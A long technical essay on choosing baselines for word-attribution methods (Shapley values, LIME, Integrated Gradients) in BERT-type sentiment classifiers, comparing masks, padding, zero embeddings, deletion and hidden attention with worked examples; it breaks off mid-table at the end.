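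Whether a masked sentence is familiar to the model also depends on the stage of training. Balkır and colleagues observe that a masked sentence is in-distribution for the pretrained model but out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned one, because it is unlike the inputs used for fine-tuning. Hase and colleagues likewise judge a fine-tuned model's inputs against its fine-tuning data. It is doubtful that a fully masked sentence is in-distribution even for the pretrained model, since pretraining always left most of the words in place.

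The defence of [MASK] as a baseline works better for diffusion language models, which learn to predict masked tokens at every position. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses [MASK] as the baseline for such a model and argues that training makes it a learned representation of "no information at this position". That is plausible because the output being explained is a word prediction, the same task the model was trained to do with masked inputs. The paper's claim that Integrated Gradients follows a path of states the model was trained on seems too strong. Both ends of the path occur in training, but the points between them are mixtures of two embeddings. The SST-2 model, by contrast, was later trained for sentiment classification on inputs without masks.

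### What could push the score to one side?

The simplest explanation is the bias in the last layer, since a constant that favours "negative" would affect every input. But in the SST-2 model, this bias is probably too small. Hugging Face's model card lists a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 32, so three passes through the data take about 6,300 steps. If the developers used Adam, the usual optimiser, each step moved a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most. Two biases that start at zero could then end up about 0.13 apart, while the logit for 11 masks is −0.69. Anyone can check this estimate by reading the two biases from the published model file. A constant bias also can't explain why the score changes with the number of masks.

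Sridhar and colleagues call missingness bias a "superficial artifact" of the output because a linear correction of the logits reduced it in their tests. But such a correction can cancel a shift that arose in any layer, so its success doesn't show where the bias originates.

The class balance of the training data could affect a masked sentence's score through the whole network. A classifier that had to give every input the same prediction would minimise its training loss by predicting the class frequencies in its training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions often move towards this constant prediction as inputs become less like the training data. They saw the trend on eight datasets, including Amazon reviews classified by DistilBERT. In their image networks, unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the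 later layers, so the accumulated bias terms determined the output.

This account predicts a positive score for a fully masked sentence, because about 56% of the SST-2 training examples are positive, which corresponds to a logit of 0.23. But all the published masked scores for the model are negative. The evidence that the account holds for text is also fairly weak. The unfamiliar Amazon reviews were ordinary prose by other users, and Kang and colleagues kept only the ones the model misclassified. A model is often unsure about the reviews it gets wrong, so this selection alone could bring its predictions closer to the class frequencies.

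One of their exceptions may be more relevant to masks. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs predicted higher ages, further from the constant, as the researchers added a certain kind of noise. They suspect the network had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. A row of masks might similarly share some internal feature with negative sentences.

Length is the only candidate explanation that has been measured directly for this model, but nobody has separated the effect of the number of masks from the effect of their positions. If attention were spread equally over all tokens, the two markers' share of it would fall from 15% with 11 masks to 2% with 105, which might contribute to the rise in the logit over that range. Their share would then fall only from 2% to 0.4% between 105 and 498 masks, so the drop in the logit there probably has another cause.

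Position could plausibly explain that drop. The model card gives a limit of 128 tokens for fine-tuning inputs, and Hase and colleagues report that the SST-2 training examples average only 11. In a row of 498 masks plus two markers, 372 tokens have position embeddings that fine-tuning never adjusted for sentiment. The software accepts ready-made embeddings in place of token numbers, so a tester could check the effect of position without retraining. One test would vary the number of masks while giving them all the same position embedding. A second would keep 11 masks and move them to later positions.

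The mask's own representation is harder to assess. Meng and colleagues ran five million tokens through RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once intact. At each layer they counted how many directions accounted for 90% of the variation in the vectors. The count was generally lower for the intact text, and the gap was larger in the deeper layers. They conclude that pretraining reserves some of the network's dimensions for [MASK], and they prove a version of this for the attention mechanism alone.

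This could matter for sentiment because of how the head learns. The gradient of its first weight matrix has the form

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_1} = \sum \delta\, h^{\top}$$

where δ is the error signal for a training sentence and h is its final [CLS] vector. If no training sentence produces an h with a component in some direction, the head's response to that direction stays at its random starting value. A fully masked sentence that pushed h in that direction would get a score that depended partly on chance.

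Meng and colleagues did not test this. They measured vectors at all tokens, while the classification head uses only the [CLS] vector, and their masks were surrounded by real words that could supply information. A direct test would collect the [CLS] vectors of the SST-2 training sentences, find the directions they occupy, and remove everything outside those directions from the masked sentence's [CLS] vector. If the logit then moved close to 0, the removed part would be the main cause. If it barely changed, the masks would be activating features that real sentences use too.

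The influence of the random seed is also untested. Hase and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on SST-2 with ten seeds, and those models would be suitable for such a test, but they compared the models' accuracy after removing words and left the seed's effect on explanations to future work. The published SST-2 scores can't be used to measure the seed's influence because they all come from one trained model. The IMDb classifier that leans positive differs from that model in both training data and seed, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the seed's effect.

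An experiment could compare how much the seed and the class balance affect masked scores. A researcher would draw subsets of 40,000 SST-2 examples that are 30%, 50% and 70% positive, and fine-tune DistilBERT on each with ten seeds. If masked scores follow the class frequencies, the average logits should be near −0.85, 0 and 0.85. If the seed dominates, scores will differ more between models trained on the same subset than between the subset averages. Hase and colleagues needed about an hour to train each SST-2 model on one consumer graphics card, so thirty models would take little more than a day.

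Running each model on 1 to 126 masks would also show whether the effect of length depends on the seed. A curve with the same shape in all thirty models would suggest that the effect comes from something they share, such as the pretrained position embeddings.

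## How does a non-neutral baseline change the scores of individual words?

A baseline that leans negative raises the total of the word scores. If an explanation method satisfies completeness, the word scores of a review with a logit of 3 add up to 3 when the fully masked sentence scores 0, and to 5 when it scores −2. Which words receive the extra 2 depends on the method and on how the classifier scores partly masked sentences.

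### When every mask carries the same sentiment

Take a classifier that simply adds up one contribution per token. Word i contributes wᵢ, and a mask contributes m wherever it stands. With the words in S visible, the logit is

$$v(S)=\sum_{i\in S} w_i+(n-|S|)\,m$$

Revealing word i removes one mask and adds one word, so the logit changes by

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)=w_i-m$$

whatever else is visible. The Shapley value is an average of such changes, so it is also wᵢ − m. Suppose the words of "the film was wonderful" have weights of 0, 0, 0 and 3, and m is −0.5:

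| Word | Weight | Score if m = 0 | Score if m = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| was | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| wonderful | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| total | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Three words with no sentiment now look mildly positive, and together they account for 30% of the total. If m were positive, they would look negative.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, derive the same kind of formula for a linear model with independent features. When the reference is the average input, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. A feature with an average value therefore scores zero, just as a word scores zero with a mask baseline if its weight equals m.

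*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) gives an example from a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year. The model gave a low prediction for a person with no capital gains. When this prediction was explained using reference inputs from the dataset, capital gain scored −0.03. With reference inputs made of uniformly random values, nearly all of which included some capital gain, it scored −0.79. Over 90% of the people in the dataset have no capital gains, so the large score comes from the unusual references.

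A non-neutral baseline doesn't always distort the word scores. Suppose the classifier adds a constant of −2 to every input and masks contribute nothing. Four masks still score −2, but the constant cancels out of every difference, so the words score 0, 0, 0 and 3. Both classifiers give the masked sentence the same score, but only the earlier one makes "the" look positive. The baseline's score alone therefore can't show whether neutral words have inflated scores.

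### When only the fully masked sentence is off

Now suppose that the classifier scores every partly masked sentence correctly, and only the value of the empty coalition changes, by an amount d. That value enters each word's Shapley value once, with a weight of 1/n and a minus sign, so

$$\phi_i' = \phi_i-\frac{d}{n}$$

For a two-word review, let the logit be 0 with only the first word visible, 3 with only the second, and 3 with both. If the fully masked review scores 0, the Shapley values are 0 and 3. If it scores −2, then d = −2 and each word gains 1:

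$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(0+2)+(3-3)\big]=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(3+2)+(3-0)\big]=4$$

Because every word's score shifts by the same amount, the words stay in the same order from most negative to most positive, but their signs and their order by absolute size can change. For example, a shift of 1 turns scores of −0.8 and 0.5 into 0.2 and 1.5. The first word had the larger effect and counted against the review, but after the shift it has the smaller effect and counts in the review's favour. A tool that picks out the most important word by absolute size would then choose the second word instead of the first.

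In the published runs of the SST-2 model, this shift is small for each token. It is about 0.06 for the input of 11 masks, which has a logit of −0.69, and about 0.0015 for the excerpt of about 105 tokens in SHAP's notebook, which has a masked logit of −0.16. In that excerpt, "the" and "is" each score 0.46 and "this" scores 0.33. The baseline can't account for even one of these scores, because its total distance from neutral is only 0.16, although the words resemble the inflated neutral words in the table above. More likely causes are interactions with nearby words, as in "Worth the entertainment value", or the model's errors on partly masked sentences.

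Equal shares are exact for ordinary Shapley values, but the notebook runs SHAP's PartitionExplainer. According to SHAP's documentation, PartitionExplainer arranges the words in a hierarchy of groups and computes Owen values, which divide the credit group by group. If each group splits in two, each part receives half of the group's share of the shift. For example, if "a fine film" is grouped as "a" and "fine film", and d is −2, then "a" gains 1 while "fine" and "film" gain 0.5 each. If "a" had a score of 0 and "fine" had 0.4, they end up at 1.0 and 0.9, which reverses their order by signed score. If all words are equally deep in the hierarchy, the shares are equal again. For linear models, Owen values equal Shapley values, so the result wᵢ − m also holds for PartitionExplainer.

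### When partly masked sentences are off too

Both examples belong to a more general case. Let δ(S) be the masking error, defined as the masked logit minus the logit that perfectly removing the same words would give. Nobody can observe perfect removal, so δ is useful for reasoning but can't be measured directly. With no masks there is no error, so δ(N) = 0.

Shapley values have a property that Kumar and colleagues list as additivity: the scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of the scores for each. A word's reported score is therefore its score under perfect removal plus the Shapley value of the error:

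$$\phi_i(v+\delta)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(\delta)$$

If δ depends only on the number of masks, the words are interchangeable in this second term and get equal shares. The shares add up to δ(N) − δ(∅) = −d, so each of the n words again gets −d/n. The errors at intermediate numbers of masks cancel out, however large they are.

The ranking of words by signed score can change when the error depends on which words are masked. Suppose that under perfect removal "surprisingly good" has a logit of 3, "surprisingly" alone 1, "good" alone 2, and the empty review 0. The Shapley values are then 1 for "surprisingly" and 2 for "good". Now suppose the network processes the mask in "[MASK] good" partly as if it were "not", so that this input has a logit of only 0.5, and the other logits don't change. The Shapley values become 1.75 for "surprisingly" and 1.25 for "good", which reverses their order even though the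 fully masked review is still neutral.

Attention can produce unequal shares even if the network does not predict the missing word. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a one-layer classifier whose output is a linear function of an attention-weighted average over the tokens. In a toy version with one attention head and no markers or position effects, let "wonderful" have a value of 6, every other word a value of 0, and a mask a value of −1. Let "wonderful" also receive three times the attention of any other token. "The film was wonderful" then scores 3, and the fully masked sentence scores −1.

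With a mask value of 0, the Shapley values would be 0, 0, 0 and 3. With a mask value of −1, they are about 0.21 for each neutral word and 3.38 for "wonderful". Splitting the extra 1 equally would add 0.25 to each word, but "wonderful" gets more because revealing it removes a mask and also draws attention away from the remaining ones.

### Effects on leave-one-out, LIME and Integrated Gradients

When every mask contributes m in an additive model, the choice of method makes no difference, but it matters a great deal when only the fully masked sentence is off:

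| Method | Change per word if each mask adds m | Change per word if only the fully masked sentence is off by d |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −m | none, for two or more words |
| Shapley values | −m | −d/n |
| LIME, default weights | −m, apart from regularisation | almost none, except in very short texts |
| Integrated Gradients | −m | unequal shares that add up to −d |

**Leave-one-out** depends entirely on sentences with a single mask. The score of a long row of masks, whether 10% positive or neutral, doesn't show how the model scores those sentences. In the "surprisingly good" example, leave-one-out gives "surprisingly" a score of 2.5 and "good" a score of 2, while perfect removal would give 1 and 2. Covert and colleagues also describe the reverse method, which adds one word at a time to an empty input, so each word's score would include the full −d.

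**LIME** does include the fully masked sentence in its standard implementation, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe it. For each of 5,000 samples, the program draws how many words to remove, from one up to all of them. (By default it deletes them, but a developer can substitute masks.) The weight of a sample from which a share t of the distinct words is missing is

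$$\psi(t)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right),\qquad \nu=0.25$$

A sample's weight is 0.50 when half of its words are missing and e⁻⁸, about 0.0003, when all are. For a text of 11 different words, roughly 455 samples would be fully masked, but their combined weight would be about 0.15, less than that of one sample with a single word missing.

LIME still gives half-masked sentences a lot of weight. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that LIME's coefficients are linear in the model, so errors on those sentences carry over into the word scores. How much each error matters depends on the bandwidth ν. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth.

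In Integrated Gradients, an error in the baseline's score also affects the start of the path, because the network's output varies continuously with the embeddings. The gradients there determine how the error is divided among the words. If the error faded equally in all directions from the baseline, each word's share would be proportional to the squared distance between its embedding and the [MASK] embedding, so a word twice as far from [MASK] would receive four times as much. Real errors are unlikely to be so regular, but there is no reason to expect equal shares.

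A non-neutral baseline usually doesn't change the attributions of the start and end markers. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes a baseline that keeps the markers' own embeddings so that their attributions stay at zero. The attributions of the words then add up to the whole difference between the sentence's score and the baseline's score.

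### The same two words with two placeholders

In SHAP's example "I like this movie.", the apparent effect of "like this" depends heavily on the placeholder. In the newer run of the notebook, the full sentence has a logit of 5.16. The logit falls to 0.60 when masks replace "like" and "this", but only to 4.22 when a single ellipsis replaces both words. The apparent effect of "like this" is therefore 4.56 logits with the masks and 0.94 with the ellipsis.

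The probability that the sentence is positive falls from 99.4% to 64.6% when masks replace "like this", but only to 98.5% when the ellipsis does. An explanation that picked "like this" as its rationale would have a comprehensiveness of 0.35 with masks and 0.01 with the ellipsis, so it would look reasonably good or nearly worthless depending on the baseline.

Neither number is the true effect. An ellipsis has associations of its own, and the tokenizer splits it into three full stops, which makes the input one token longer. The gap also varies between runs. In the older run, the two effects were 5.19 and 5.70 logits, with the ellipsis producing the larger one. The demonstration involves no fully masked sentence, so checking the baseline's score would not have revealed the discrepancy.

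### Why subtracting the baseline's score doesn't help

Some programs, including the shapiq example, subtract the baseline's score from every output. In the two-word review above, the values −2, 0, 3 and 3 become 0, 2, 5 and 5. The Shapley values are still 1 and 4, because they depend only on differences between outputs. Merrick and Taly include the same subtraction in their definition of the Shapley calculation, and classical game theory defines the value of an empty coalition as 0. The subtraction can make the results harder to interpret, because readers no longer see that the masked review scored −2.

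Adding d/n back to every Shapley value is a better idea, but it assumes that the error depends only on the number of masks. In the "surprisingly good" example, d is 0, so the correction changes nothing and the order remains wrong. The correction also assumes that an empty review should score 0. A developer who wants to explain how a review differs from the average review would reject that assumption.

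Baselines that change with length also distort comparisons between sentences. Suppose three reviews all have a logit of 2. With the published masked scores of the SST-2 model, the word scores would add up to 2.69 for a review of 11 tokens and to 2.16 for one of about 105. For a review of 148 tokens in the notebook with visible padding, they would add up to 4.17. The third review would seem to contain almost twice as much positive evidence as the second, although both have the same logit.

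Averaging a word's score over many reviews combines scores measured against different baselines. SHAP's notebook draws a bar chart of each word's mean score over 20 excerpts. The problem is probably minor there, because the notebook cuts every excerpt to 500 characters, which keeps their lengths similar. It would be more serious in a collection with both single sentences and full-length reviews.

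### Does a baseline have to be neutral?

Merrick and Taly argue that an attribution always explains a prediction in contrast to some reference, and that the person asking for the explanation should choose that reference deliberately rather than look for a neutral, "informationless" input. If grading software gives a student a B+, for example, it makes sense to compare the work with submissions that received an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all submissions. They also explained why a loan model predicted that a high-income applicant would probably be rejected. The applicant's income and credit score both received attributions of 0.00 when compared with all applications, but 0.02 when compared with accepted applications.

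On this view, a masked sentence that scores 10% positive is a legitimate baseline if the developer discloses it. The word scores then explain why the review scored higher than the masked sentence, and the 0.5 for "the" is correct because replacing a mask with "the" raises the logit.

Kumar and colleagues also read Shapley values as contrasts. They cite Tim Miller's review of research on explanation, which found that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. But they point out that the average prediction may not correspond to any actual case, so people may never have expected it. A row of masks has a similar weakness. Merrick and Taly themselves require references to be relevant to the input, and few readers want to know why a review scored higher than a row of 150 masks. The comparison may therefore be useless to them even if the report is honest about its baseline.

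Others hold that a baseline should represent absence. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the observation that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) describes the baseline as the roughly neutral value a feature would take if it were missing. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) likewise introduces it as a way to contrast an input with "information being absent". A reader who thinks of baselines this way will conclude from a score of 0.5 for "the" that the model treats "the" as praise.

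The evidence on how people read these scores is indirect but favours the second side. Kumar and colleagues describe a study in which Kaur and colleagues looked at data scientists who used SHAP. Many of the data scientists misunderstood what the scores represented but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for use.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested eight ways to define an absent feature with 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, in 3,735 case reviews. None reliably made decisions more accurate. Compared with no explanation, explanations with an average-value baseline raised the odds of a more confident answer by about half. Participants rated explanations with a zero baseline as less clear than most. The cases used tabular data, not text. The argument for disclosure also depends on readers correcting for a baseline once they know its score, which neither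 study tested.

In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) call a model's output neutral if it is the threshold at which the user's decision changes, and they argue that the baseline should have exactly that output. For a shop that flags reviews scored under 50% positive, the baseline should have a logit of 0, while a 20% threshold would require a logit of about −1.4. This proposal is compatible with Merrick and Taly's view, since it amounts to choosing the contrast that matters for the decision.

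Their experiments only partly support it. On synthetic data and on credit-card defaults, theirs was the only baseline for which the model's confidence fell steadily to zero as they removed features. But removing every feature leaves only the baseline, which they had chosen so that the model would have zero confidence, so the confidence had to end at zero. When they retrained the models without the top-ranked features, their baseline did best on the credit-card data, but references drawn from the dataset did best on the synthetic data.

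A neutral score also doesn't prove that the baseline contains no information, since praise and blame can cancel out. Izzo and colleagues note that even a one-layer network with several continuous inputs has infinitely many inputs with the same neutral output. Suppose the tokens of a mixed reference text contribute 2, −2, 1 and −1. In the additive model, the scores of "the film was wonderful" are then

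$$0-2=-2,\qquad 0+2=2,\qquad 0-1=-1,\qquad 3+1=4$$

The word scores add up to 3, the sentence's logit, so this baseline passes the checks for neutrality and completeness. Yet "the" looks strongly negative and "film" strongly positive, because each score also reflects the sentiment of the reference token that the word replaced.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) identifies a related ambiguity, since the same value can be a real input or a placeholder for a missing one. A black pixel, for instance, may be part of the picture. A person can always recognise [MASK] as a placeholder because no ordinary film review contains it, but the classifier's response to it still depends on training.

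## Do padding, zeros, deletion or hidden attention make a better baseline?

No fixed alternative to [MASK] is reliably neutral, and ordinary fine-tuning rarely teaches a classifier to treat any of them as missing information. In a comparison of five removal methods, BERT-type models kept the most accuracy with masks or hidden attention, but the rankings of masks, zeros and padding differ in other tests.

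### What the network receives

DistilBERT's first layer computes LN(e + pᵢ) from a token's embedding and its position embedding. The alternatives differ in what they put in place of e, or in whether they keep the position at all:

| Removal method | What the first layer computes for a removed word | What remains when every word is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Visible [PAD] | LN(e_PAD + pᵢ) | a row of padding tokens |
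| [UNK] | LN(e_UNK + pᵢ) | a row of unknown-word tokens |
| Zero embedding | LN(pᵢ) | positions without words |
| Mean embedding | LN(ē + pᵢ), where ē is the average embedding | the same average vector at every position |
| Deletion | nothing | [CLS] and [SEP], side by side |
| Hidden attention | the word's usual vector, which no other token takes in | [CLS] and [SEP], with a gap between their positions |

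Padding, [UNK], zeros and averages all replace the word's embedding with another vector. The network processes that vector in the same way as a mask, so the score can lean positive or negative for the same reasons.

**Padding** carries no text, and a model trained with visible padding could plausibly learn to treat it as uninformative. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025), which presents a method for finding the words behind a prediction, uses a row of [PAD] tokens as its uninformative input. It argues that models learn to treat padding this way because programs add it during training whatever the text or label. But the attention mask usually hides the padding, so [PAD] has no effect on the output and the model learns nothing about it. A tool that later leaves the padding visible gives the classifier a token it never had to process in training.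 SHAP's notebook does this, and its base values fall to about 10% positive.

Researchers also disagree about the [PAD] embedding. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* describes it as untrained, so it could happen to lie close to a meaningful word. Sinha Roy and Kundu suggest that training may have changed it. When the attention mask hides padding, the embedding gets no gradient from the training task, which favours the view that it is untrained.

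**[UNK]** has one advantage over [MASK] in that it may appear during fine-tuning. Some developers use word dropout, which replaces random words with [UNK] during training. Without it, [UNK] is rare because BERT's tokenizer splits most unfamiliar words into known pieces.

**The zero embedding** was the original recommendation for text. Sundararajan and colleagues reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, so a vector of length zero should represent a complete lack of importance. They conceded that it doesn't correspond to any valid input. Their text models were a convolutional network that classified questions and a translation system built on LSTMs, an older type of network that processes words in sequence.

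The argument is weaker for BERT-type models. With e = 0, only the position embedding is left, and layer normalisation scales it up to the size of an ordinary token's vector. The attention layers therefore receive a normal-sized vector that no training sentence produced.

A program can also go wrong by shrinking the whole sum s = e + pᵢ towards zero instead of just the word's part. Layer normalisation removes any common factor, so

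$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha s) = \mathrm{LN}(s)\qquad\text{for }\alpha>0$$

apart from a tiny constant in the formula that prevents division by zero. Integrated Gradients would then run the network on practically the same input at every step. Almost all of the change in output would happen in a jump next to zero, which the steps would miss. The completeness check would expose the problem, because the attributions would add up to roughly zero instead of the difference between the two outputs.

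Programmers can also confuse zeros with padding, because [PAD] has token ID 0 in BERT's vocabulary. A baseline filled with zeros consists of padding tokens if the zeros are token IDs, and zero vectors if they are embedding values.

**The mean embedding** is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, with rare words counting as much as common ones. A transformer can give it almost any score, as it can for any other point between word embeddings.

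Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2024), in *Which Neurons Matter in IR?*, tested padding and zeros as neutral baselines for MonoBERT, a search model that classifies a passage as relevant or not relevant to a query. They averaged the probability of "relevant" minus the probability of "not relevant" across 1,000 inputs, so 0 would be neutral. The average was 1 for the original inputs, 0.21 when [PAD] replaced every token (an average probability of about 60% for "relevant"), and 0.67 when zero vectors did (about 84%). They chose padding, but did not test [MASK]. When they replaced only the query, with either padding or zeros, the average stayed at 1, meaning the model was still certain that the passage was relevant even without a query.

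Models such as GPT-2, which generate text from left to right, have no [MASK] token. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* recommends padding for them, and Sinha Roy and Kundu accept either padding or zeros. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues that both are out-of-distribution inputs for these models, which were never trained to treat them as missing information.

### Deleting a word or hiding it

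Deletion introduces no unfamiliar token. Deleting "not" from "This film is not good" leaves "This film is good", an ordinary sentence of the kind used in fine-tuning. But deletion can also change what a sentence claims. Here it reverses the opinion, so the score of "not" measures the contrast between two opposite opinions. Other deletions leave fragments, and deleting a word moves every later word one position earlier.

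If a tool deletes every word, only [CLS] and [SEP] remain, whatever the length of the original. An 11-token comment and a 150-token review therefore share a baseline, which makes the totals of their word scores comparable. But the model's score for that baseline isn't guaranteed to be neutral, just as it isn't for a row of masks.

Hidden attention keeps the word in the input but prevents the other tokens from taking in information from it. Let sᵢⱼ be the raw attention score between positions i and j, and let mⱼ be 0 for a hidden token and 1 for a visible one. The attention weights are then

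$$a_{ij}=\frac{m_j\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k m_k\,e^{s_{ik}}}$$

A hidden token gets an attention weight of 0, and the weights of the visible tokens grow so that they still add up to 1. The visible words keep their original positions. The identity of a hidden token doesn't affect the score, so hidden [PAD] tokens and hidden words give the same result. When a tool hides every word, [CLS] can attend only to itself and [SEP], and sentence length can affect the score only through the position embedding of [SEP].

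Training partly prepares the model for tokens hidden from attention, since attention masks hide padding. But padding normally comes after [SEP], so training doesn't include hidden gaps in the middle of a sentence.

In a classifier that uses mean pooling, the transformer's final vector at a removed position still enters the average even if the token's embedding was multiplied by zero. *What You Read is What You Classify* removes tokens this way, so for a model with mean pooling it also multiplies the transformer's output at those positions by zero before pooling. Hidden attention has the same problem if the pooling step includes hidden positions.

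Integrated Gradients can't easily use deletion or hidden attention, because its path must start from a baseline embedding at every position. Hase and colleagues used hidden attention for LIME but [MASK] embeddings for Integrated Gradients.

### How much accuracy survives

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: [MASK] tokens, hidden attention, deletion, zero embeddings, and averaging the predictions over likely substitute words. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 and on SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges how one sentence relates to another, using ten random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Each method removed the same tokens, so any difference in accuracy came from the method of removal.

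Masks and hidden attention were the two best methods. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.61 percentage points on SNLI and 2.42 on SST-2 for BERT, and by up to 5.48 on SNLI and 4.72 on SST-2 for RoBERTa. Zero embeddings were up to 10.45 points worse than masks for BERT on SST-2, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than hidden attention for RoBERTa on SST-2. Averaging over substitute words often trailed the best method by more than 10 points.

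Hase and colleagues used accuracy as a proxy for how far the altered inputs are out-of-distribution. Accuracy is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't measure neutrality. Suppose one removal method leaves every positive sentence with a logit of 3 and every negative sentence with a logit of −3. A second method lowers all the logits by 2, to 1 and −5. Both methods retain 100% accuracy, but the second has a strong negative bias that would affect the word scores.

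Accuracy is even less useful for judging the baseline. Like the missingness bias measure, it depends only on which class wins, so it treats a baseline that scores 49% positive the same as one that scores 10%. The experiment stopped at 80% removal, so it is best read as evidence about partly emptied sentences. These sentences matter most for leave-one-out and LIME, which give the fully emptied sentence little or no weight.

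The ranking also depends on how the model was trained. After Hase and colleagues trained BERT on sentences with words removed, the differences between the methods almost disappeared. Masks and hidden attention therefore seem to do better largely because they resemble inputs the model had already seen in training.

### Masking one word at a time

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* gives each word its own baseline, in which only that word is replaced with [MASK], so it avoids the fully masked sentence. For each word, the method moves from this baseline to the real sentence and accumulates gradients along the way. The paper proposes this because ordinary Integrated Gradients changes all words at once, so the points along its path may have a different meaning from the original sentence or none at all.

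Completeness now holds for each word separately. If x̄ⁱ is the sentence with word i masked, the attributions of that word's embedding components add up to

$$\sum_j \mathrm{SIG}_{ij}(x)=F(x)-F(\bar{x}^{\,i})$$

The right-hand side is the leave-one-out score. The method then divides all the word scores by a common factor, which doesn't affect their order. With an exact integral, Sequential Integrated Gradients would therefore rank words in the same order as leave-one-out with [MASK]. With the paper's 50 steps, a 25-word sentence takes 1,250 gradient computations, while leave-one-out needs 26 ordinary runs of the model.

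The method also inherits the limitations of leave-one-out, so any sentiment that a single mask carries among real words still enters the result.

### Do tests that mask words favour a mask baseline?

Two other variants of Integrated Gradients change the path as well as the baseline. The first, from *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021), uses [PAD] as its baseline and replaces the straight path with a bent one that passes close to real words in the vocabulary.

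Sinha Roy and Kundu found that the intermediate points could be unevenly spaced or far from both ends. Their uniform version marks evenly spaced points on the straight line, then picks a real word near each point and adjusts that word's vector so that every component moves in only one direction along the path. They also changed the baseline to [MASK], so it is hard to tell which change helped.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* tested several methods with both baselines, so its results can separate the two effects. The table shows scores for DistilBERT on SST-2. Log-odds here is the change in the log-probability of the predicted class after masking the top 20% of words, and more negative is better. The uniform version's results come from Sinha Roy and Kundu, and the rest come from *Sequential Integrated Gradients*.

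| Method | Baseline | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | [PAD] | −0.954 | 0.251 | 0.273 |
| Discretized | [PAD] | −1.222 | 0.310 | 0.237 |
| Sequential | [PAD] | −1.993 | 0.466 | 0.108 |
| Integrated Gradients | [MASK] | −1.96 | 0.445 | 0.151 |
| Discretized | [MASK] | −1.69 | 0.384 | 0.167 |
| Uniform discretized | [MASK] | −1.653 | 0.389 | 0.165 |
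| Sequential | [MASK] | −2.02 | 0.473 | 0.099 |

The discretized path beats the straight one with a padding baseline but loses to it with a mask baseline. The discretized and uniform discretized methods score nearly the same when both start from [MASK], so the new baseline could account for almost all of the uniform version's improvement. This comparison uses results from two papers, but their scores for ordinary Integrated Gradients with padding are close (log-odds of −0.954 and −0.950), which suggests that they used similar setups.

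However, these tests may favour [MASK]. Integrated Gradients with a mask baseline estimates the effect of replacing words with masks, and a test that masks the top-ranked words measures much the same thing. With a padding baseline, the method estimates the effect of replacing words with padding, but the test still measures the effect of masking them. Leave-one-out can match the test even more closely. If the rationale is a single word and the test replaces it with [MASK], comprehensiveness is exactly that word's leave-one-out score, measured in probability.

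*Sequential Integrated Gradients* also tests a method that multiplies the gradient at the real input by the input's embedding. This method has no baseline, so its results should be the same in the padding runs and the mask runs. For BERT on SST-2, its comprehensiveness (0.092) and sufficiency (0.439) are the same in both, but its log-odds change from −0.454 in the padding runs to −0.263 in the mask runs. The log-odds test therefore seems to have used a different replacement in each set of runs, probably the baseline token, so its results aren't comparable between baselines.

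Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are safer to compare. [MASK] still greatly improves ordinary Integrated Gradients on both, raising comprehensiveness from 0.251 to 0.445 and lowering sufficiency from 0.273 to 0.151. Part of this gain could come from the match between baseline and test if the tests replaced words with [MASK] both times, but not if they deleted words. The paper describes the tests as masking, while Sinha Roy and Kundu describe sufficiency as removing words, so it's unclear which method the tests used.

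Sequential Integrated Gradients gives nearly the same results with [PAD] as with [MASK]. A single [PAD] among real words apparently affects DistilBERT much as a single [MASK] does, but the choice matters far more when the placeholder fills the whole sentence.

A better experiment would evaluate every baseline with every kind of replacement. If the mask baseline did best only when the test also used masks, its advantage would come from the test. If it also did best under deletion and hidden attention, the evidence for it would be much stronger.

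### Planted shortcuts

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* tests explanations without removing any words. The researchers insert artificial tokens into copies of real training examples and let those tokens determine the label. They train a model on the original data plus these copies, which make the dataset 20% larger. An explanation of the model should rank the artificial tokens highest.

They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In another, that token counts only if a second special token is present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. To confirm that the models had learned the shortcuts, the researchers tested them on new shortcut examples. These models classified almost 100% of the examples correctly, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%.

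Precision is the share of the one or two top-ranked tokens that were planted. The table gives the results for BERT on SST-2, and then the average over all nine combinations of three shortcuts and three datasets (SST-2, IMDb and a collection of toxic Wikipedia comments). Integrated Gradients explains the logit here, and LIME uses 3,000 samples.

| Method and placeholder | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair | Average of nine |
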